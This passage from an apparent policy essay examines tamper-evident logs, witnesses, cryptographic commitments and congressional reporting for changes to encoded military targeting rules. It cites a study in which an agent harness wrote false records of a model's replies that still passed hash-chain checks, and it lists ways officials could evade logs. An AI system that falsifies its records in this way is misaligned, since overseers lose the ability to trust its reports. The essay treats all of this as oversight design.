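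Rodriguez said he expected the agency "to protect its people". Protecting officers is a good reason to restrict who may see a tape, but a sealed copy held by the inspector general would have protected them too. Fear of punishment is a weak safeguard for records. Prosecutors investigated Rodriguez and his colleague Gina Haspel but charged neither, and Haspel was the nominee to lead the CIA when ProPublica published *Haspel, Spies and Videotape*.

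In January 2003, CIA staff were still exchanging messages about what would make the tapes "an official record". A control scheme for encoded legal rules should define what counts as an official record before anyone makes the first change.

### What each entry should contain

The table fills in the necessary fields for the invented request to lower a threshold from 0.9 to 0.7. For each field, the last column gives a problem from the earlier cases that recording it would have exposed.

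| Field | Example | Problem it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new rule, with definitions | 0.9 to 0.7; civilians wrongly flagged rise from 1.1% to 6.3% | "Imminent" changed meaning while the word stayed |
| Legal opinion relied on | Exact text, including any e-mail or note of oral advice | OLC often advised before it wrote |
| Factual premises | "The software misses 20 of 50 fighters", with source | The CIA said it would not repeat techniques a substantial number of times |
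| Signers | Name, office and what each person approved | One official asked to waive his own review |
| Time | Request, approval and installation | The boat strike memo postdates the order |
| Affected systems | Scoring software in one district, for drone cameras only | Techniques outlived the memo behind them |
| Test results | 100 people flagged, 60 of them civilians | Tests covered safety features but not definitions |
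| Expiry | 90 days, then back to 0.9 | Waivers had no end date |

Signers should approve the exact values, because a signature under "the proposed change" could also be used to authorize a different value, such as 0.6. Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that approval for an AI agent to send an e-mail should likewise name the recipient and the attachment, because a click on "confirm" does not show what the person authorized.

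*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) stresses that software should create the record when the event happens, since a record that staff assemble afterwards is partly a reconstruction. Wei and Shu would also log prompts, human interventions and the outcomes of actions, which would let a reviewer connect a changed setting with its results. The log should also include refused requests, which the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) tends not to put in writing.

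### Fingerprints, chains and trees

A tamper-evident record lets other people detect a later alteration or deletion. It relies on a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of fixed length (256 bits for SHA-256, a common one). The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single number in it, say from 0.9 to 0.7, gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so the hash can be used to identify the file.

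In a hash chain, the software adds the previous entry's fingerprint to each new entry before hashing it. If H is the hash function and hᵢ is the fingerprint of entry i, then

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁).

If a clerk edits entry 40, its fingerprint will no longer match the one stored in entry 41, so anyone who recomputes the chain will find the mismatch.

An administrator who controls the whole log can still recompute every fingerprint from entry 40 onward. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI-assisted genome design, acknowledges that its chain cannot expose this while one party controls both the log and the checking software. The administrator can also delete the last ten entries, because the first 990 entries of a valid chain of 1,000 are themselves a valid chain. To detect either change, an outside party has to keep the latest fingerprint and the number of entries.

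Chains are also slow to check. To confirm that the first entry still belongs to a chain of a million, a reviewer has to recompute a million fingerprints. A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes every entry, then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one fingerprint, the root, remains.

Suppose a reviewer already holds the root of a log with eight entries. To prove that entry 3 is present, the log's operator sends her three fingerprints: that of entry 4, the joint one for entries 1 and 2, and the joint one for entries 5 to 8. She hashes entry 3 and combines the result with each fingerprint in turn. If the final result matches the root, entry 3 is in the log.

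Doubling the log adds one fingerprint to the proof. A log of 1,024 entries needs 10 fingerprints, and a log of 1,048,576 entries needs 20, which take up only 640 bytes.

The same tree can show that nobody has removed an entry. Suppose the reviewer saved the root when the log had four entries, and it now has eight. The operator sends her the joint fingerprint of entries 5 to 8. Combined with her old root, it gives the new root only if the first four entries are unchanged. Other sizes need a few more fingerprints. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, gives a formula that puts the maximum at 21 for a log of a million entries. The proof covers only changes made since she saved the old root.

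### Why outsiders must hold the root

Web browsers already depend on such logs. A website proves its identity with a certificate from one of several hundred certificate authorities, any of which could issue a false one. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz 2026) describes how, under Certificate Transparency, the authority submits each certificate to public logs. Each log returns a signed promise to add the certificate, typically within 24 hours, and browsers reject certificates with too few promises, usually fewer than two. Website owners can then search the logs for certificates they never requested. Such searches exposed several improper certificates from the company Symantec.

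The system detects false certificates but does not prevent them. This limitation is more serious for a targeting rule than for a certificate, because a strike may take place before anyone reads the log.

A dishonest operator can also keep two versions of a log. The Defense Department could show its inspector general a version containing entry 41 and show a congressional committee one without it. Each would find that entries had only been added to its version. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and conclude that users have to trust each log. Treitz reached a similar result in a formal analysis of the basic system, but found that an extension in which Google checks promises collected from Chrome users removed the need for an honest log.

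Another remedy is to have witnesses, each of which keeps the last root it saw and signs a new one only after checking the proof that nothing was removed. Under the specification *tlog cosignature*, readers accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. If k of n witnesses must sign, any two groups of signers share at least 2k − n members. Under a 3-of-5 rule, an operator who wants two versions of the log accepted needs only one dishonest witness to sign both. A 4-of-5 rule raises that to three dishonest witnesses, but the log can't publish if two witnesses are absent.

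Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that custodians around the world hold 15 dedicated witness devices, and that a single team is responsible for all of them. Five offices that answer to the same Secretary would have a similar weakness.

Witnesses do not read the entries, so they need no clearance to see secret rules. A court clerk, a congressional office or an allied ministry could serve as a witness. Keeping a copy of a fingerprint should raise far fewer constitutional objections than giving a legislator or a judge a vote on a targeting setting, because the witness does not approve anything.

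### Committing to a secret rule in public

The department could publish a classified rule's fingerprint without publishing the rule, but a plain hash is unsafe. If an enemy knows the standard form and only the threshold is secret, he can hash all 101 versions from 0.00 to 1.00 and see which one matches. Officials therefore add a long random number r and publish

c = H(r, rule).

Without r, the enemy cannot test guesses about the rule. Officials also cannot substitute a different rule later, because they would have to find another rule and number with the same hash. Cryptographers call c a commitment.

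*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) proposes this sort of cryptography for secret laws. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a version for sealed surveillance orders from US courts, in which a judge would publish a cryptographic commitment to each order on a public ledger. If a court later releases the order, the public can check that it is the right document and is complete, according to MIT News' *Holding law enforcement accountable for electronic surveillance*.

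A commitment could have narrowed the argument over the boat strike memo, which OLC issued three days after the first strike. If OLC had committed to a finished text before that strike, it could have kept the whole text secret then and proved later that it already existed.

Officials can also use a zero-knowledge proof to establish a limited fact about a hidden rule. They could show that the secret limit on wrongly flagged civilians is below a public ceiling of, say, 2%, without revealing the figure. Frankle and colleagues built statements whose level of detail the courts could adjust, and found their methods efficient enough for the whole federal judiciary. A proof about the written limit would not show how many civilians the software wrongly flags in practice.

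The timing of entries in the public log can still help an enemy. If the log usually gains two entries a week and gains 14 on one Tuesday, the enemy may guess that an operation is near and move his forces. To prevent this, the department could add exactly 20 commitments every day at noon, filling unused places with commitments to the words "no change". Inspectors with clearances would open all 20 to check that no real change is hidden among the fillers. The department would need a separate rule for days with more than 20 real changes. If a change were later disclosed, the public would learn only the date it was logged, but witnesses on a classified network could record the exact time.

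A commitment does not preserve the document. If officials destroy the rule or lose the random number r, the public knows only that something existed. Fingerprints of the CIA's tapes would have shown investigators that recordings were missing, but could not have restored them. The department should therefore give a copy of each full entry, including r, to a second custodian whom the Secretary cannot order to destroy it.

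### The "legal interlock" proposal

Blycha and colleagues would enforce their machine-readable legal instruments through a "legal interlock", a component that also creates signed records. The interlock checks each act in advance, then allows it, denies it, refers it to a person or forwards it to another control system. For each act, it records the system's identity, the version of the clause applied, the verdict, the time and a fingerprint of the data involved. The parties can also choose an encrypted recording, modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder.

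A separate public registry of systems would link its records in a chain and sign its latest state at intervals. Anyone who has kept a copy of an earlier signed state could detect an alteration, even one made by the registrar.

The design would improve on a log of settings by connecting each rule to the acts it governed. An inquiry into a strike could see which version of the mission plan applied and who had approved it. In the paper's fictional military example, a search-and-rescue drone loses contact in the mountains, applies the clauses stored on board and sends back its records once it reconnects.

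Blycha and colleagues report that a version is running in simulations at a supercomputing facility, but they have published no results. They have yet to write a formal specification and a full threat model, and they leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. They describe no fielded military use. The closest tested system they cite is a rule-enforcing layer for government chatbots, which improved all four models in a trial with about 12,600 scored responses. Its developers limited their recommendations to single-turn advice, so the trial provides little evidence about drones.

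They also admit that an interlock might forge or suppress the records it generates. When another organization's system takes part in the act, that system's interlock keeps a separate record. But when a drone attacks a building, there is no second interlock to keep one.

### Changes that never reach the log

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested how much a hash chain proves when the records come from an unreliable harness, the program that runs an AI agent and records what the agent does. They made one harness write false records in 28 runs, leaving out a reply by the model in 14 and inventing a sentence in the other 14. The harness's hash chain verified all 28 records because nobody had changed them after the harness wrote them.

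In tests on coding agents, a second record exposed alterations much more reliably than careful reading did. When researchers altered genuine records in one place each, a majority vote of human readers caught 37% of the altered copies and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones. In one test, comparing the records with a ledger kept outside the harness exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. A targeting system has the same weakness if it keeps the only record of its own changes.

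The strongest check is to make an unlogged change useless. Fielded systems could refuse any settings file that arrives without proof that it is in the log. A promise to log the file later should not be enough. Valsorda notes that browsers require only such a promise for website certificates, and that it may not be kept, whereas newer logs provide proof.

A second record, kept independently, can catch changes that are missing from the log. A network gateway run by another office could record every settings file sent to a targeting system, and auditors could compare its list with the log each week. If the gateway lists four files and the log lists three, someone has to explain the missing one. Zhao points out that one such exception disproves the claim that every change is logged, while proving the claim requires an independent record that no change can bypass.

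Some changes, such as Israel's order of 7 October 2023, involve no file that a gateway could record. Commanders should have to enter such orders in the same log. Inspectors can then look for unlogged orders by comparing approved strikes with the limits in the log.

### Software that differs from the log

Even a perfect log of settings doesn't help if the machines in the field run something else. Engineers can partly address this with reproducible builds, in which independent teams compile the published source code and check that they get the identical program. A device can also verify each piece of software at startup, beginning with code fixed in its hardware. Transparency.dev's witness devices use both methods.

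Inspectors should test the machines as well. Suppose 5% of a large fleet runs an unapproved version and inspectors fingerprint the software on 60 units chosen at random. They would miss every altered unit about 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). If only one unit in 1,000 is altered, they would miss them all 94% of the time, so random sampling is much better at detecting a widespread change than a single tampered weapon.

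The fingerprint must cover the model, the settings, the target lists and the approval rules, because replacing any of them can change who is flagged. Zhao notes that a current US draft standard for AI documentation covers only models and datasets, leaving whole systems to future work.

### Accurate records of bad law

A log would have preserved the August 2002 torture memo with the right date and a genuine signature, and witnesses would have confirmed that nobody altered it, but the memo's reading of "severe pain" would still have been wrong. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* warns that people often forget to examine the entries once they have verified that the log works properly.

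Someone with legal training and access to the full text therefore has to read the opinions behind the entries. This reviewer should work outside the office that wrote the opinions and record the best argument against each one. The log helps the reviewer confirm that the text is the one the signers relied on and find every setting that depends on it. If the reviewer rejects an opinion, those settings should return to their last approved values until the signers have reconsidered them.

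## Reporting changes to legislators, courts and the public

A log of changes is useful only to people who have access to it. Congress has passed several laws that require the executive to report decisions about the use of force, but it wrote most of them with troops and raids in mind, so a change to software can easily fall outside them. Courts get no regular notice, and judges normally learn that the executive has reinterpreted the law of war only when somebody sues.

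### Three duties written for military operations

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over President Nixon's veto in 1973. It later required notice about legal frameworks, under what is now section 1549 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, and about sensitive operations, under section 130f of Title 10.

| | War Powers Resolution | Frameworks notice | Sensitive operations notice |
|---|---|---|---|
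| Trigger | Without a declaration of war, forces enter hostilities, enter foreign territory equipped for combat, or greatly enlarge a combat-equipped presence | A change to the "legal and policy frameworks" for using force | An operation that targets specific individuals, defends US forces or foreign partners, or frees a captive |
| Deadline | 48 hours | 30 days, plus a yearly report by 1 March | 48 hours after the operation |
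| Recipient | Speaker of the House and president pro tempore of the Senate | Armed services, appropriations, foreign affairs and intelligence committees of both chambers | Armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers |
| Public part | None required, though presidents usually publish their letters | Every change and its justification, in the yearly report | None |

Presidents have sent well over a hundred reports under the War Powers Resolution and have nearly always described them as "consistent with" the resolution rather than required by it. Only President Ford, after the seizure of the ship *Mayaguez* in 1975, cited the clause on hostilities. That clause starts a 60-day limit, after which the president must end the operation unless Congress has authorized it. The president may take up to 30 more days if needed to withdraw the troops safely.

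The frameworks notice comes closest to covering a reinterpretation, because the president must report both a change and its legal justification. The yearly report must also list the groups the government considers lawful targets under the 2001 authorization against al-Qaeda, and any change in the criteria for treating a group or person as "lawfully targetable".

Compliance has been uneven. The White House's *Unclassified Annex Notification on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2021) gives 16 October 2020 as the date President Trump submitted that year's report, seven and a half months after the deadline. The notification also disclosed interim guidance that President Biden had set on 20 January 2021 and clarified a month later. The Biden administration published the notification on 4 April, though the committees may have received it sooner. Biden's *Letter to Certain Congressional Committees*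 (2022) gave notice of another change but put the new policy memorandum in a classified annex, so the public learned that the policy had changed but could not read the memorandum.

Later presidents could publish even less, because Section 1549 requires the president to publish part of "each report" but does not clearly require the same for the 30-day notices.

If Trump's authorization of 25 July 2025 changed the frameworks, the committees should have received a notice by 24 August, nine days before the first boat strike. The administration does not appear to have published one. Around 1 October, a month after the strikes began, it told several committees in a confidential notice that the president had determined the country was in a "non-international armed conflict" with drug cartels. Newspapers obtained that notice. It is also unclear whether the president submitted the yearly report due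 in March 2026.

The department sends the sensitive operations notice to the committees in confidence, so nobody outside them can check compliance. The definition of a sensitive operation also has a gap. From 2016 to 2018 it covered any lethal operation outside "a declared theater of active armed conflict", which would probably have included the boat strikes. In 2018 Congress narrowed this part to operations that target "a specific individual or individuals".

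The department could therefore argue that it need not report the boat strikes, since the military reportedly did not have to identify the people aboard first. But the strikes might still fall under the definition because the department claims to be defending allies, and the definition still covers operations "in defense of foreign partners".

### How two administrations read "hostilities"

The executive can avoid a reporting duty, or the consequences of a report, by reinterpreting the word that triggers them. In March 2011 President Obama ordered US forces to join an air campaign in Libya. He reported it to Congress on 21 March, so the 60-day limit expired on 20 May. Congress had not authorized the campaign, but American aircraft kept supporting NATO's operation and American drones kept firing missiles.

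Caroline Krass, then acting head of the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), and Jeh Johnson, general counsel of the Department of Defense, reportedly believed that these operations were hostilities. Obama accepted the contrary view of Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, and Bob Bauer, then White House counsel.

In June Koh explained to a Senate committee why the campaign did not amount to hostilities. He relied on the combination of a limited mission, little danger to American forces, little risk of escalation and modest military means. Congress had not defined "hostilities", and earlier administrations had also read the term narrowly, so his position had some basis. But Obama had bypassed the usual procedure, in which OLC settles legal disagreements between agencies. The campaign lasted until 31 October.

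Trump reported the first boat strike on 4 September 2025, so the 60-day limit fell on 3 November. Shortly before then, T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of OLC, told lawmakers that the strikes were not hostilities either. An administration official said that drones launched from distant naval vessels carried out most of the strikes, so the boats' crews could not endanger Americans. The strikes continued through 2026.

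Gaiser's position is harder to defend than Koh's, because the official's explanation depended mostly on the safety of American personnel. It also fits poorly with the claim that the United States is in an armed conflict with the cartels. "Armed conflict" and "hostilities" belong to different bodies of law, so the government can assert the first and deny the second without strict contradiction. But the House committee that drafted the War Powers Resolution in 1973 replaced "armed conflict" with "hostilities" because it thought "hostilities" somewhat broader. The administration claimed an armed conflict to justify the killings, then denied that the broader term applied when it would have set a time limit.

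If fighting counts as hostilities only when it endangers American forces, the 60-day limit will matter less as weapons need fewer people near the fighting. A fleet of autonomous aircraft could bomb a country for months without putting any American at risk. A better trigger for a report would be something officials can count, such as weapons fired or people killed.

### Duties about autonomous weapons

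Since 2023 Congress has added reporting duties that refer to autonomous weapons by name. The 2024 defence authorization act requires the Secretary to brief the defence committees within 30 days of modifying Directive 3000.09. DefenseScoop's *Congress wants alerts on any DOD autonomous weapons policy revamps* (2023) quotes the provision, which requires the briefing to describe the modification. The provision appears as section 251 in *Congressional Notification of Changes to Department of Defense Policy*, in AGORA's archive of AI laws. It does not require the department to inform the public, and it covers changes to the directive rather than to the weapons that officials approve under it. The department has apparently not revised the directive since January 2023, so the duty may never have applied.

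The 2025 act required a yearly report to Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, a requirement that DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* (2024) described shortly before the act passed. Section 1061 of the 2026 act extended the report to legal reviews and created the 30-day notice of waivers. The committees should learn from these additions which weapons the lawyers have cleared, but the additions do not clearly require the department to report later changes to the legal interpretation built into a cleared weapon.

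The 2027 act may add more requirements. The Senate committee's draft would regulate design, for example by requiring a way to end an engagement, but a design requirement does not oblige anyone to report a changed setting. In the House, the chairman's draft, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, has a separate part for "directive report language", which committees use to ask the department for briefings without writing the request into law. A committee could use it to ask to be told when encoded rules change. The department would usually comply but would have no statutory duty to do so.

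Congress already has a partial model in its rules for cyber weapons. Under section 396 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the Secretary must give the defence committees the "aggregated results" of legal reviews of these weapons every quarter, and must report any use of the weapons within 48 hours. Aggregated results could hide a loosened rule, since a count of approvals and refusals does not show what the lawyers approved. The neighbouring section on sensitive cyber operations more usefully ties the duty to report partly to expected harm, since one of its triggers is a medium or high estimate of collateral effects. However, the department makes that estimate itself and could set it too low.

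### Whether a changed threshold would trigger a report

Suppose officials lower the threshold in the invented district from 0.9 to 0.7. The only existing reporting duty that might apply is the frameworks notice, because nobody has sent troops anywhere, modified the directive or waived a review. Whether the notice is required depends on whether a threshold is a "criterion" for targeting or merely a technical setting.

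| Change | Duty most likely to apply | How officials could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold lowered from 0.9 to 0.7 | Frameworks notice | Call the change a technical adjustment |
| Cartel added to the list of enemies | Frameworks notice | Argue that an existing policy already covered it |
| Looser legal opinion, software untouched | Frameworks notice | Call it advice about existing law |
| Senior review of a weapon waived | Waiver notice | Classify the weapon as exempt from review |
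| Directive 3000.09 reworded | Briefing on the directive | Issue separate guidance instead |

Under current law, the department could probably change the threshold without telling Congress, even though the change makes the software flag six times as many civilians. Officials could reasonably argue that engineers change many settings, and that a duty to report each one would overwhelm the committees with paperwork. But this change matters much more to the people in the district than many changes of wording do.

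### The lawsuit that released the al-Awlaki memo

When Congress does not hear of a new legal interpretation or does not publish it, anyone can request the document under the Freedom of Information Act. The act's exemptions include classified information (Exemption 1) and privileged documents such as confidential legal advice (Exemption 5).

The *New York Times*, two of its reporters and the ACLU used the Freedom of Information Act to seek the government's legal opinions on targeted killing. In January 2013 Judge Colleen McMahon ruled for the government but remarked on the "Alice-in-Wonderland nature" of her conclusion. She could find no way to make the executive disclose why it considered some actions lawful when they seemed to conflict with the Constitution.

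In April 2014 the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ordered the release of a redacted version of the July 2010 memo. The judges held that the government had given up its right to keep the legal analysis secret because Attorney General Holder and other officials had defended the killings in speeches and the Justice Department had released its white paper. The memo became public that June, almost three years after al-Awlaki's death.

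This ruling gives an administration a reason not to explain its legal theory in public, because it may then have to release the underlying opinion. It has a better chance of keeping the opinion secret if it says only "our lawyers approved it."

### The lawsuit over the boat strike memo

The ACLU and the Center for Constitutional Rights requested the boat strike memo on 15 October 2025 and sued on 9 December. Officials had often mentioned the memo but explained little of it, so the two groups relied instead on the working law doctrine. Under that doctrine, an agency that applies a legal opinion as its effective rule cannot keep the opinion secret merely by labelling it advice.

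In its May brief, the ACLU (2026) argued that the executive, including the Department of Defense, had expressly adopted the memo. Its evidence included testimony on 30 April by General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Justice Department (2026) replied that the ACLU had misread both the law and the testimony. In July the ACLU (2026) sent the judge further testimony, from acting Attorney General Todd Blanche. The Justice Department (2026) answered that Blanche did not make decisions for the president or the Defense Department, and that legal advice is "only one of many inputs" into a decision to use force.

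That answer is right about the decision to begin a campaign, since a president also considers intelligence, diplomacy and cost. It is less convincing about what happens afterwards, because an opinion functions as a rule once the Defense Department relies on it to decide which strikes are lawful.

Judge Engelmayer reached a similar conclusion on 30 September 2026. The ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale* (2026) quotes his finding that the department had treated the memo as "its effective law and policy governing the boat strikes". The government therefore lost the privileges for advice that precedes a decision and for communications between lawyer and client.

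Engelmayer left open whether a third privilege, the presidential communications privilege, still protected the memo. This privilege protects advice that helps a president decide, and he held that it covered the memo when OLC wrote it. The government could have lost the privilege by circulating the memo beyond the president's close advisers for other purposes. To find out whether it had, he ordered a sworn list of everyone who had had access to the memo, with names, titles, dates and reasons. The government could file the list under seal for only him to see.

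If access had been as limited as the government maintained, the list would have given it what Engelmayer called "a straightforward path to victory". On 8 October, the government instead asked him to withdraw the order, arguing that circulation within the executive can never waive the privilege and that giving a judge the list would violate the separation of powers. He rejected both as "baseless" on 27 October.

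The ACLU's case page lists a further government brief and a second declaration by an OLC lawyer on 10 November, an order about that declaration on 17 November and the government's reply the next day. Kalmbacher (2026) reports in *ACLU says Trump admin 'abrogated' all its own excuses* that the ACLU filed a brief on 20 November arguing that these submissions confirmed that the presidential privilege does not apply. The judge had apparently not yet ruled in early December.

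Even if the ACLU wins, the public will probably not see the whole text. Kalmbacher reported in September that the two sides had moved closer on the exemptions for classified material, which could have allowed a redacted release. Engelmayer now has the memo, so one person outside the executive and Congress can read it. He must decide whether the public may see it, but he cannot rule in this case on whether the strikes are lawful.

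The presidential privilege also gives the government a reason to withhold a legal opinion from the officers and engineers who have to apply it and need to know its limits, because the government might then have to publish anything it shows them. If it withholds the opinion, they have to rely on somebody else's summary.

An encoded legal rule would be a strong candidate for working law, because software applies it every day and nobody could plausibly call it preliminary advice. But the working law doctrine overrides only some of the privileges under Exemption 5, and the government could still withhold a properly classified rule under Exemption 1. A requester would also have to know that the rule existed before asking for it.

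### What secrecy protects

OLC defends confidentiality chiefly as a condition of good advice. *Declaration of Ryan Watzel* (Watzel, 2026), by a career lawyer in the office, emphasizes candour, clients' trust and the president's need for confidential counsel. Officials who expect their questions to become public may ask fewer of them and act without advice. This concern is serious for drafts and for proposals that the government rejects. It is weaker for a final opinion that officials need as protection from prosecution, because they have a strong reason to ask for it anyway.

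The government also has military reasons for secrecy. ABC News' *US could be forced to release legal justification for boat strikes* (2026) reported the administration's position that national security prevents it from releasing that justification. The location of a target or the source of a report plainly deserves protection. A numerical setting may deserve it too, because fighters who knew that software flags anyone who visits three particular buildings in a week could avoid being flagged by visiting only two.

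An argument about what "armed conflict" means would probably be much less useful to an enemy. The administration released a redacted version of its Venezuela memo ten days after the raid. In April 2011, while the Libya campaign was still going on, OLC published its opinion on the president's power to use force there. These examples suggest that lawyers can usually separate legal reasoning from operational facts when the government wants them to.

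Changes to legal rules that are not made public create "secret law". People cannot object to a rule they have never seen, and voters cannot judge officials who apply it. Secret briefings of Congress only partly solve this problem. Members first read the boat strike memo after the 60-day limit had passed. They could not quote it in a public debate, and voters could not check a senator's criticism of it against the text.

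These considerations favour publishing legal interpretations and restricting most numbers and target data to people with clearances. The two categories will sometimes overlap. A legal definition that lists suspicious behaviours, for example, is also operational guidance. Officials might also move a controversial interpretation into a classified annex by adding a number to it, so somebody outside the office that wrote the rule should check each redaction.

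### A notice of a changed encoded rule

A useful notice would have a public part and a classified part. For the invented change from 0.9 to 0.7, it might contain the following:

| | Public part | Classified part, for the committees |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Certainty required before software flags a possible fighter | Threshold lowered from 0.9 to 0.7, with the model version |
| Effect | More people flagged, including more civilians | Fighters flagged rise from 30 to 40, civilians from 10 to 60 |
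| Legal basis | The interpretation in full, and whether it is new | The opinion, e-mail or note of oral advice |
| Scope | One system, for surveillance only, for 90 days | The district and the units that use it |
| Disagreement | Whether any reviewer objected | Each objection, with the reply |
| Record | A cryptographic commitment to the entry | The full log entry |

The duty to report a change should depend on its effects, because officials can rename a change more easily than they can hide a test result. For example, a rule could require the department to report any change that adds a group to the list of enemies, alters a definition, or adds more than half a percentage point to the share of civilians wrongly flagged.

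Officials could get around the last condition by loosening the rule in small steps. Thirteen changes of 0.4 points each would raise the share from 1.1% to 6.3% without a single report. The department should therefore compare each new setting with the last one it reported, rather than with the one before it. The second step would then require a report, because the total increase would be 0.8 points.

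The committees should receive notice before any loosening of an encoded rule takes effect. Section 130f already requires the department to give 14 days' notice before it changes its procedures for reporting sensitive operations. Congress therefore gets more warning of a change to those procedures than of a new interpretation of who may be attacked. A 14-day notice period would also suit planned changes to encoded rules. For an emergency override, notice within 48 hours of activation is more realistic.

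A waiting period gives the committees time to ask questions, hold a hearing or propose a law. It would not give them a veto, so it avoids the main problem in *INS v. Chadha*, where the Supreme Court distinguished such "report and wait" provisions from the veto it struck down. A president might still object that a delay interferes with his command of the armed forces, but the exception for emergencies would weaken that objection.

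A missed deadline should also have a consequence, which existing reporting duties largely lack. Fielded systems could be built to reject a planned loosening of the rules until the log contains a receipt from the committees' staff and the 14 days have passed. The clerk issuing the receipt would confirm only that the notice had arrived. Staff should have to issue it within a day, since a committee could otherwise block the change by not acknowledging the notice.
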